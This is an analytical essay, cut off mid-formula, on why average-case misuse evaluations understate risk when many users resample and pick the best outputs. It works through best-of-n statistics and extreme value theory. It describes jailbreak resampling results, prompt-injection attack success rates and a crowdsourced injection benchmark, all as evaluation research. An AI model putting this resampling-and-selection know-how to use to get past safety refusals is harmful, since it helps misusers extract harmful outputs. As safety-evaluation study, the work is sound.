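# Why average-case evaluations understate misuse risk when many users select the best outputs

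## What a misuse evaluation averages over, and who selects afterwards

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model would help someone do harm, and how well. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside researchers often run their own afterwards. The testers send the model requests it ought to refuse, and a judge (a person or, often, another model) marks each response as harmful or harmless. Some evaluations measure quality instead of willingness, such as how persuasive a model's text is or how often people mistake its images for photographs. Testers usually report an average as their main result.

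Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document that the company released alongside that language model in September 2026, contains a typical example. Its "harmless response rate" is the share of harmful prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The rate was 94.67% when the testers reached the model directly, and 99.53% on the company's consumer website, where the model works under standing safety instructions. (The model is no longer the newest: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.)

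An average of this sort describes an output drawn at random, but someone misusing a model can ask again when it refuses, discard clumsy drafts and use the best result. Other people then share some of what that person posts and ignore the rest. The average may therefore be a poor guide to the outputs that cause harm.

### Three levels of averaging

Language models choose each word partly at random, so a model can refuse the same request nine times and then answer it in full. The per-sample rate is the probability that a single output is harmful. For a fixed query, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability the elicitation probability. A tester who draws one response per prompt learns very little about it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety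 evaluations draw only one response or a handful per prompt, so they cover a wide range of inputs but hardly examine the spread of outputs for each one. When Angell and colleagues sampled five small open models extensively, some queries produced harmful answers only at the scale of 10,000 draws.

The headline number also averages over prompts, so two very different models can get the same score. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of complying with each of 100 harmful requests, while another always complies with one of them and never with the other 99. Both have an average per-sample rate of 1%. If each request is tried 100 times, the first model will comply at least once with about 63 of them, while the second will still comply with only one.

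Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a real case of this. They put 100 malicious requests to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings. Single attempts succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from a practically zero chance of success to a slightly larger one.

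Anthropic's card reports both kinds of figure for a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material which an AI agent will read. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. Had the rate been 9.26% in every scenario, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40, so the successes must have clustered in some of them. (Safety classifiers had diverted about 95% of the requests to an older model, so the figures describe the product more than the new model itself.)

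All of these rates depend on which prompts the testers chose. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define the probability of a severe behaviour for a model and a stated distribution of prompts together, and their estimates varied substantially between distributions. Developers often pick hard prompts on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an average "safe completion rate" on conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. An average can also be too high because the prompts are less harmful than their label suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

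A fixed list of prompts counts each prompt once, whether one person a year would send it or ten thousand a day. One way to weight each kind of request by how often people make it is to replay real traffic. OpenAI researchers did this in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a study that covered about 1.3 million conversations. They took past conversations, removed the old model's reply and had the new model write another. But this method also averages the few users who matter most for misuse with everyone else. If one user in 10,000 wants help with a crime and gets it half the time, and everyone sends equally many messages, the rate is 50% for that user and 1 in 20,000 across all traffic.

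Evaluations also differ in what they count. In its standard tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI judged only the final response. In simulated mental-health conversations with the same model, it reported the share of all assistant messages that complied with policy. Anthropic counts a long conversation as a success only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. A conversation with one bad message out of ten assistant messages would therefore score 90% under OpenAI's per-message method and zero under Anthropic's.

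### Who selects after generation

Selection begins with the individual user. Best-of-n means generating n outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. The selector can be a person comparing drafts, a scoring model, a platform's ranking, or an audience.

Chouldechova and colleagues reexamine a published comparison of two methods for getting round a model's safety training. The inventors of one method drew 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it counted as a success. The method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival method that got a single response per request. These rates measure different things. If each response to a request has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so the number of responses alone could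 account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each request under every setting, and found that success was only modestly higher when the judge itself picked the response than when the scoring model did. The scoring model was a good selector, as expected given that it had the same kind of training as the judge, but a person choosing among drafts may do much worse.

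Evaluators sometimes have several runs in hand and report the middle one. Anthropic ran each of two simulated influence campaigns eight times at each difficulty level, with a version of the model that lacked most of its training to refuse, and published the median score out of 32 at the hardest level. Someone who could run eight campaigns and continue with the best would care about the top score. For Fable 5.1's underlying model the median in a voter-suppression scenario was 29.5, so the best run can have scored at most 2.5 points more. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 it was 18.5, which leaves room for a much larger difference. (The targets were simulated too, so neither score measures an effect on people.)

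Many users working separately add another stage of selection, because they compete even without knowing of each other. If a thousand people try to run a scam with a model's help, others will copy the scripts that bring in money. Security testers reproduce this selection deliberately. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems, runs public contests in which people write prompt injections, and it built a benchmark from 1,804 submissions that worked well across several models. Attacks selected this way can still fail against some models. According to Anthropic, an attacker drawing on this collection succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15.

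Platforms and audiences make the last selection. A ranking system shows a few posts to many people, and readers share fewer still. Suppose 1,000 users each generate ten images and post their favourite, and ten of the posts spread widely. The public then sees ten images out of 10,000. If every selector had judged perfectly by how convincing the images were, those would be close to the ten most convincing of all. In practice, people also share fakes because they are funny, and moderators remove some of the worst material, so selection at this stage can also reduce harm.

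### How harm depends on the outputs

How much selection matters depends on how outputs cause harm. Sometimes the harm is additive, as when a person uses a model to write abusive messages to strangers. The expected harm is then the number of messages times the average harm per message, so the average is the right figure even when a few messages are far crueller than the rest. But it has to be the average over the messages the person actually sends. If they send only the cruellest tenth of what the model wrote, an average over everything it wrote will be too low.

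An at-least-one harm requires only one successful output. Jones and colleagues give the example of instructions for making chlorine gas. Someone who wants them can keep asking until the model complies, and gains nothing from a second copy. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Best-output harm depends on the quality of the best output. A romance scammer who needs a profile picture can generate fifty portraits and use the one that looks most real. It makes no difference to the victim how bad the other forty-nine are. The quality of the best portrait rises with the number generated, and how fast it rises depends on how the portraits vary in quality. A single fraud can involve more than one kind of harm. The scammer picks a portrait once, then writes to thousands of people, and the losses add up over everyone who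 pays.

Additive and at-least-one harm come apart most clearly when failures are rare. Take a per-sample rate of 1 in 10,000, the same for every output:

| Outputs drawn | Expected number of harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% |

A tester who draws 1,000 outputs will see no failures about nine times in ten. At the same average rate, users who draw a million will get about 100 harmful outputs. If harm is additive, it grows a thousandfold with use, and harm per output stays the same. But if a single harmful output is enough to cause the harm, the probability of that harm rises from under 10% to near certainty.

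The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly equal to the expected number, which is one. That approximation works only when the expected number is far below one. Here the chance is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful output. Over a week, the chance of at least one rises to 99.9%.

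More testing helps only up to a point. OpenAI says its replay method is limited to behaviours that occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages, and notes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million samples. That failure would still occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. For more common behaviours, the method's estimates differed from the rates OpenAI later observed by a median factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for most estimates of additive harm.

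Some evaluators already publish figures that suit at-least-one harm. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. Jones and colleagues define three measures. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and aggregate risk is the chance that one output from each of n queries includes at least one harmful one. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no individual query is likely to succeed. These figures measure only whether a harmful output occurs or how likely it is. For best-output harm, a tester also has to score how convincing or useful each output is, which is harder and usually requires people.

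### What different kinds of evidence can show

If we know how the quality of outputs varies and how accurate the selector is, we can calculate exact results for the best of n outputs. Sampling experiments on models can partly test whether real outputs fit these assumptions. They draw thousands of samples and measure per-sample rates and success at k attempts, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. These experiments are weak where they rely on a model to judge responses, because a response the model labels harmful may not be usable by anyone.

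Jones and colleagues predicted risks at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested and compared the predictions with measurements, which is a reason to trust their forecasts more than unchecked ones. But they assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption.

None of this involves a victim, so researchers need human subjects to find out whether selected fakes fool people, or whether the best of many arguments changes more minds than an average one. People in a study may look more carefully than people scrolling through a feed. Records of actual misuse are more realistic. They show what people chose to use and what spread, but they seldom include discarded drafts, so it is hard to tell how many outputs were generated for each one that surfaced. Estimates of population-level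 risk, the harm expected from all of a model's users over a stated period, have to combine these sources, along with the errors in each. Some of the inputs, such as the number of people who want to do harm, are hard to measure at all.

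## The mathematics of the best of many outputs

Suppose that a single number measures how harmful or convincing an output is, and that whoever picks among the outputs reads this number without error. (Real selectors make mistakes, so they gain less than the figures below suggest.) Call the number the output's quality, and let F(x) be the probability that one output has a quality of x or less. The best of n outputs is no better than x only if all n of them are no better than x. When the outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, those n probabilities multiply:

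P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

The formula for the chance of at least one harmful output, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is the special case in which x is the level an output must exceed to do damage and p = 1 − F(x). Angell and colleagues use the same product for queries instead of outputs. They estimate the risk of each query in a test sample, then calculate the chance that the highest risk among n future queries will exceed a chosen level.

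Selection in stages follows the same rule. If 1,000 users each post the best of ten images and a platform promotes the best post, the promoted image's quality has the distribution (F(x)¹⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ = F(x)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same as if one person had chosen the best of all 10,000 images.

### How good the best output is

An output's percentile is the share of all possible outputs that are no better than it. If outputs do not tie, the percentile of a random output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F. The highest of n percentiles is therefore at most u with probability uⁿ. Its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to describe best-of-n. Its average is n/(n + 1), so the best of ten outputs is on average at the 91st percentile, and the best of 100 at the 99th. The k-th best of n is on average at (n + 1 − k)/(n +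 1), so the tenth best of 10,000 images is on average at about the 99.9th percentile.

We can calculate these percentiles without assuming anything about how quality varies, but to know how much better a 99th-percentile output is than an ordinary one, we need the shape of the distribution. The usual starting point is the normal distribution, or bell curve. The table gives the expected value of the best of n draws from it, in standard deviations above the mean.

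| Outputs drawn (n) | Average percentile of the best | Expected best, E(n) | Large-sample approximation, √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The best of ten draws is about one and a half standard deviations above the average, and it takes a thousand draws to roughly double that gain. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), a paper on when to stop generating, starts from these diminishing returns, since each extra output takes the same compute but adds less. Someone choosing a profile picture therefore gets most of the benefit from the first few dozen attempts.

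The best output also becomes more predictable as n grows. Its standard deviation is about 0.59 for ten draws and 0.35 for a thousand. The best attempt from a large population therefore depends much less on luck than one user's best attempt does.

### Why spread matters as much as the mean

If a harm requires an output at least four standard deviations above mean quality, and quality is normally distributed, about 1 output in 32,000 qualifies. If a new model's mean is half a standard deviation higher, the threshold is only 3.5 standard deviations above the new mean. About 1 output in 4,300 then reaches it, so such outputs are about seven times as common. If instead the mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by 20%, the threshold is 4/1.2 = 3.33 of the new standard deviations above the mean. About 1 output in 2,300 then reaches it, so such outputs are about 13.5 times as common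 as they were originally.

An evaluation that reports the average would easily pick up the first change. It would miss the second completely, however many outputs the testers drew, because the average is the same. (The wider spread isn't always the worse change. For a bar below three of the original standard deviations, the higher mean has more effect. The two break even at exactly three.)

The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between models. Let model A have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let model B have mean −0.3 and standard deviation 1.2. B looks safer on average. The expected best of n outputs is E(n) for A and −0.3 + 1.2·E(n) for B, so B overtakes A once E(n) exceeds 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. This happens at n = 10, since E(9) is 1.49 and E(10) is 1.54. B's lead is tiny at first but keeps growing. Its expected best is 2.71 against A's 2.51 at 100 draws, 3.59 against 3.24 at 1,000,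 and 5.54 against 4.86 at a million. A user of model A would need more than 3,000 attempts to match what a user of model B can expect from 1,000.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate the crossover at about exp((Δμ)²/(2(Δσ)²)), where Δμ is the difference in means and Δσ is the difference in standard deviations. For models A and B this gives 3, while the true figure is 10. The estimate is too low because the formula replaces E(n) with √(2 ln n), which is too high for every n above 1. The error is still large when Δμ/Δσ is 3, where the formula gives 90 and the exact calculation gives about 440. Yano and colleagues present the formula as a rough scale, and in their own application they ignore it below 32 draws.

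A group with a lower mean and a wider spread is not a contrived case. Yano and colleagues studied reward models, which score a response by how good people would find it or how likely it is to be correct. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model, mostly in mathematics. Wrong answers had a lower average score but a wider spread in 71% of the cases they examined. (One consequence is that a selector relying on such scores can start to prefer wrong answers when n is large.)

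### The three families of tails

Output quality need not be normally distributed, and for large n only the upper tail of the distribution matters. The chance that 100 independent draws all miss the top tenth is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. So the best of 100 almost always comes from the top tenth, and the shape of the rest of the distribution has almost no effect on it.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples, turns this into a general result. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws, Mₙ, after subtracting a suitable number aₙ and dividing by another, bₙ. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles down to a limit as n grows (other than a single fixed value), that limit belongs to one of only three families. In symbols, if

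P((Mₙ − aₙ)/bₙ ≤ z) → G(z),

then up to shifting and stretching, G is one of the following:

- Gumbel: G(z) = exp(−e^(−z)). This is the limit when the tail is unbounded but thins out faster than any power of x, as normal and exponential tails do.
- Fréchet: G(z) = exp(−z^(−α)) for z > 0. This is the limit for power-law tails, where the density falls off like x^(−(1+α)).
- Weibull: G(z) = exp(−(−z)^β) for z ≤ 0. This is the limit when quality has a ceiling and the density near the ceiling behaves like a power of the distance to it.

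The theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) describes how the typical maximum grows in each case. It grows like √(2 ln n) for a normal tail, ln n for an exponential tail and n^(1/α) for a power-law tail. If the values have a ceiling, the maximum levels off at that ceiling. The next table compares one example of each, again giving the expected best in standard deviations above the mean.

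| n | Bounded (uniform) | Normal | Exponential | Power law (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.86 | 13.4 | 155 |

With ten draws, the four distributions are hard to tell apart, and the power law's best draw isn't the highest. With a million, the best draw from the power law is about 90 times as far above the mean as the best draw from the uniform distribution. A tester who looks at ten outputs per prompt therefore learns almost nothing about which distribution applies, even though the distribution determines how much a large population of users can get out of the model.

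Under a power law, the best output of a large population can be far better than anything the testers saw. Going from a thousand draws to a million makes the typical maximum ten times as large when the tail exponent α is 3. The same increase adds about 6.9 standard deviations for an exponential tail and only 1.6 for a normal tail. If quality has a ceiling, more users add almost nothing once someone's output is close to it. Many evaluation scores have ceilings, including Anthropic's 32-point score for simulated influence campaigns and the share of people who mistake an image for a photograph.

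The theorem describes a limit, and real samples may be far from it. Majumdar and colleagues call the convergence extremely slow and note that the limiting forms are very hard to see in simulations. For normal scores, however, Yano and colleagues found that a version of the Gumbel approximation with correction terms was off by only 3 to 4% on average at n = 32, which is good enough for most purposes. When F is known, we don't need to approximate, because F(x)ⁿ is exact for every n. The theorem is most useful when we have only a sample of scores and want to know about outputs rarer than any in the sample. Jones and colleagues based their forecasts of rare failures on the Gumbel case.

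### Estimating a tail from the highest scores

The standard method for such extrapolation is called peaks over threshold. The tester picks a high threshold u, such as the 95th percentile of the scores, throws away everything below it, and studies by how much the remaining scores exceed it. A companion theorem says that for a wide class of distributions, these excesses approach a single family as the threshold rises, the generalised Pareto distribution:

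P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets their shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means the excesses have an upper limit. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential decline that corresponds to the Gumbel family.

The fitted curve gives the level that one output in n should exceed. If a share q of outputs lies above the threshold u, this level is u + (σ/ξ)·((nq)^ξ − 1), or u + σ·ln(nq) when ξ is zero. If a tester sets the threshold at the top 5% of outputs, the one-in-a-million level is 10.8σ above it when ξ = 0, 19.5σ when ξ = 0.1, and 6.6σ when ξ = −0.1. An error of 0.1 in the shape parameter ξ can therefore nearly double the estimated distance above the threshold.

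ξ is hard to estimate that precisely. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses the standard large-sample result that the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses, which are the scores above a chosen threshold. A test with 1,000 outputs has 50 scores in its top 5%, which gives a standard error of about 0.14 when ξ is near zero. The 95% range then runs from roughly −0.28 to 0.28, which includes both tails with a firm upper limit on scores and heavy power-law tails. Zhou calculates that telling apart two models whose ξ differs by 0.1 takes at least 1,570 excesses for each model, or about 31,400 prompts at the 5% threshold.

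Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates the tail separately for each prompt to choose how hard to select, describes the trade-off. A high threshold keeps only the most extreme scores, so the tail formula stays accurate but there is very little data to fit it to. Lowering the threshold makes the estimate more stable but brings in ordinary outputs that the formula isn't meant to fit.

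### What is known about real tails

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the upper tail of scores for a single prompt. The researchers took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem from Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, had the model finish each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with a reward model. The bulk of the scores was lopsided and irregular, but the top 20% closely followed a truncated Gaussian, which is the upper part of a normal curve. On a plot of observed against predicted quantiles, the truncated curve had an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.996 and 0.999 for the two partial answers, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. Nine more examples, judged by eye, showed the same pattern.

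If this holds generally, the expected best of n outputs is μ + σ·E(n) for large n, with E(n) taken from the first table. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal curve that fits the tail, which can differ from those of all the outputs. Li and colleagues estimate them from the mean and variance of the top tenth of a small sample, and prove that under their assumption the forecast error shrinks roughly as √(ln n/m), where m is the number of outputs in the sample.

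They also tested whether the mean or the predicted best result is a better guide to which openings lead to the best answers. Their search method generates several openings for an answer, tries each a few times, and spends the rest of the budget on the most promising one. On 30 competition problems with a budget of 500 answers each, the total reward was 91.2 when the method chose the opening with the highest predicted best result, and 61.5 when it chose the opening with the highest mean.

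I would not lean too hard on the Gaussian fit, though.

The evidence comes from one small model, one mathematics competition and one reward model. R² values on quantile plots are also high for poor fits, and the curve that scored 0.971 visibly missed the extremes. Only about five of 5,000 draws fall beyond the 1-in-1,000 level, which is too few to show what happens at one in a million.

In other data, the normal curve often fails to fit the distribution as a whole. Yano and colleagues fitted several curves separately to the scores of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems, which came from an older open model, Pythia 12B. With one of their reward models, the normal curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in 41% of cases for correct answers and 9% for incorrect ones. A skewed version of the curve passed in 56% and 41% of cases, respectively. The tails could still be Gaussian,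 because the test covers all the scores, but using the overall mean and standard deviation in the first table can mislead.

Zhou studied the toxicity of text, which is closer to misuse. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts once, and a classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. At first the tails looked extremely heavy, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. But this fit was unreliable because the highest scores were bunched just below 1, the maximum for a probability. Zhou converted each probability s to the logit scale, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. For the top 1% of scores, the estimates of ξ then ranged from −0.18 to 0.00, so the tails were light. The top 1% of a normal distribution would give roughly −0.1, so these results fit well with what Li and colleagues found.

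Zhou's other checks show how easily a tail estimate can go wrong. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. When the same completions were scored by how improbable the text was under another model, the scores did not fit the generalised Pareto distribution at any threshold tried. Each model also produced only one completion per prompt, so these tails reflect both differences between prompts and differences between outputs.

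So the available measurements suggest light tails, at least for these scores, but none of the scores measures harm. A reward model trained on mathematics rates whether an answer looks correct, and a toxicity classifier responds largely to offensive language. Three of the completions that Zhou reprints scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a football supporter's rant about losing, and a quarrel between passengers and a driver. The football rant seems unlikely to hurt anyone, yet it scored almost the same as the other two.

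Even a score that ranked outputs perfectly by harm would not show how much more harmful one output is than another. Suppose scores are normally distributed and harm doubles with every standard deviation. An output at the expected top score among a thousand, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, then does 9.4 times the damage of a typical one. An output at the expected top score among a million does 29 times the damage. But if harm levels off once a fake is good enough to fool its target, the best of a million may do no more damage than the best of a hundred. Such changes of scale don't affect percentiles, so the expected percentile of the best of n outputs, as a fraction, is still n/(n + 1). The figures in standard deviations apply only to the scale used to measure them.

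### When outputs resemble one another

F(x)ⁿ is also correct only if the draws are independent. Repeated requests with one fixed prompt usually are, since they share only the prompt and the settings, but F must then be the distribution of outputs for that prompt. Evaluations normally pool outputs from many prompts, and these vary more than outputs from a single prompt. Applying the pooled F to one user's repeated attempts therefore overstates how much those attempts vary.

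A simple model shows the size of the error. Let quality be the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that differs between outputs, both normal, and let r be the prompt's share of the variance. Any two outputs from one prompt then have a correlation of r. For a randomly chosen prompt, the expected best of n outputs is √(1 − r)·E(n). If r is 0.5, a thousand outputs have an expected best of 2.29, the same as about 56 independent draws from the pool. A million outputs have an expected best of 3.44, the same as about 2,000 independent draws. A thousand users who each write their own prompt and draw a single output have an expected best of 3.24, because they also sample a thousand different prompts. Many users are therefore a bigger risk than one persistent user who draws the same total number of outputs.

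The effective number of samples depends on whether they are used to estimate an average or to find the best output. For estimating an average, n outputs with correlation r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand outputs are therefore worth only two independent ones for estimating an average, but 56 for finding the best. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports effective numbers for estimating an average. In one set-up, repeated judgments by a Gemma 4 model correlated at 0.99, so two of them were worth 1.005 independent judgments. In another, with Qwen3 8B, two were worth 1.24. At a correlation of 0.99, the simple model above puts the best of a thousand outputs only about a third of a standard deviation above the average. Judgments probably vary less than free text does, so this is likely to be an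 extreme case.

Correlation can also weaken as outputs get further apart in a sequence, for instance when a user keeps revising one draft and each version resembles the last few. Majumdar and colleagues use a heuristic argument to show that such a sequence can be divided into blocks about as long as the correlation lasts. The best outputs of different blocks are then nearly independent, so the number of blocks replaces n. If the resemblance lasts for about ten versions, a thousand revisions form about a hundred blocks. No general theory covers correlation that extends over the whole sequence, so each such case needs its own calculation.

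Exact repeats don't make the draws dependent, but they show that a few outputs take up most of the distribution, so a smooth curve describes it badly. In *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a study of machine translation, about 90% of second samples drawn independently were identical to the first. At that rate, a hundred draws would produce only about 11 different translations. Translation leaves a model little freedom. Longer texts will rarely match word for word, but they can still overlap heavily. *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) compared 16 attempts by one reasoning model at competition mathematics problems and found that up to 80% of four-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) occurred more than once. Some of that repetition is stock phrasing, which is weak evidence of whether the attempts were equally good.

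Users can also get more variety than independent sampling gives. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent samples with two alternatives: asking for several candidates in one response, and asking for them one after another with the earlier ones in view. Both alternatives produced more varied responses of comparable quality. *Ladders in Chaos* found the same for short sequences of translations, where the second sample almost never repeated the first. In longer sequences, though, the model repeated itself more often than independent samples did. Someone who asks for ten different versions of a scam message may therefore do better than the pooled or single-prompt formula predicts for ten draws, but can't count on the same advantage for a thousand.

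## What happens when the selector makes mistakes

Someone choosing among drafts of a persuasive message can see how convincing each draft looks, but not how many minds it will change. How much they gain by choosing depends on selector accuracy, ρ, the correlation between the selector's scores and the outputs' real effects.

### The gain from an imperfect choice

Let the real effects of a model's outputs have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and rescale the selector's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If scores and effects are jointly normal, outputs with score s have an average effect of μ + ρσs. The highest of n scores is on average E(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Putting E(n) in place of s gives

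expected gain over a random output = ρ × σ × E(n)

Suppose the effects of messages on support for a policy have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a user picks the best-looking of 100 messages with ρ = 0.3. Since E(100) is 2.51, the expected gain is 0.3 × 2 × 2.51, or about 1.5 points. A perfect selector would gain 5 points on average, and would do better than this user even when choosing from only three messages. About 22% of the time, the user's pick will be less effective than the average message.

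*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for a selector whose score is real quality plus an irrelevant component. If the irrelevant component has v times the variance of real quality, the selector keeps a share 1/√(1 + v) of the gain from perfect selection. This share equals ρ, so v is about 10 when ρ = 0.3.

The next table gives the expected gain in percentage points when the spread is 2 points.

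| Selector accuracy (ρ) | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

Improving the selector's judgement increases the gain more than adding drafts does. Doubling ρ doubles the gain, while increasing the number of drafts from 100 to 10,000 raises it by only about half.

For persuasive text, ρ is hard to estimate. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. That is probably too high for a user picking drafts, because it is corrected for measurement noise and a user's own judgement is noisy. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) raises the more basic objection that correlations across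 individuals can't show that people rank messages correctly. If agreeable people praise every message and also change their minds easily, ratings will correlate with persuasion even when all the messages are equally good.

Direct tests of ranking give less reason to expect that users can pick the best output. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public. Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages, and their forecasts correlated with the results. Every group expected larger effects than the researchers observed,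 but overestimating every message by the same amount doesn't change which one looks best. A value of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable illustration for unaided human judgement, but the true figure could be close to zero.

### The winner's curse

A selector can test messages rather than judge them, by showing each one to a few people and keeping the one with the highest measured effect. The winner's measured effect will usually be higher than its real effect. Each measurement combines the real effect with random error, and a message is more likely to come first if its error was positive. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

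*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the bias exists even when two options are equally good. Each measurement is right on average, but the higher of the two overestimates the true value on average.

The same normal model gives the size of the bias if the measurement errors are independent of the real effects. If the effects have a spread of 2 points and ρ is 0.3, the measured effects have a spread of 2/0.3, or 6.7 points. The winner among 100 messages will measure about 16.7 points above average, but its real advantage is 1.5 points. In general, the real advantage is ρ² times the measured one, which is 9% in this example.

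A second test on fresh subjects removes the bias, because its random errors did not affect which option won the first. On average, the second test will show an advantage of 1.5 points. But if it has as few subjects as the first, its random error will have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so a useful retest needs many more subjects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on online experiments, calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive.

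Other corrections require fewer resources. In sample splitting, the tester uses half the data to pick the winner and the other half to measure it. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the results. Shrinkage pulls each measurement towards the overall average, and in the example above it would multiply the winner's apparent lead by 0.09. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected figure did best when they were far apart.

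*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives a possible real example. An appeal to reciprocity seemed to increase people's intention to follow COVID-19 guidance. About two weeks later, the researchers repeated the test under nearly identical conditions and found no significant effect. They suggest that the earlier result may have been a false positive, though opinions about the pandemic may also have hardened in the meantime.

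Because of the winner's curse, publishing the highest measured effect among 100 messages can exaggerate the user's gain from selection many times over, whereas reporting the average understates the misuse risk. Shrinking the estimates toward their mean corrects the published figure but doesn't make the message any less persuasive. If every message was tested on the same number of people, shrinkage also doesn't change which message ranks first.

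### A race between two tails

In the jointly normal model, generating more outputs always helps if ρ is positive. Real selectors can do worse than the model predicts, because a score that is informative about ordinary outputs may be misleading about the highest-scoring ones. Yano and colleagues analyse this problem for tasks where each output is either good or bad, such as mathematics problems with a known answer.

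Suppose each output is good with probability p. Among n outputs, about np are good and n(1 − p) are bad, and the selector succeeds only if the highest-scoring good output beats the highest-scoring bad one. For large n, extreme value theory describes both of these top scores. Each has a typical level, b, and a typical size of random fluctuation, a. Writing c for good (correct) outputs and w for bad (wrong) ones, the chance of success is approximately

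P(αZ_c − Z_w > −β), with α = a_c/a_w and β = (b_c − b_w)/a_w

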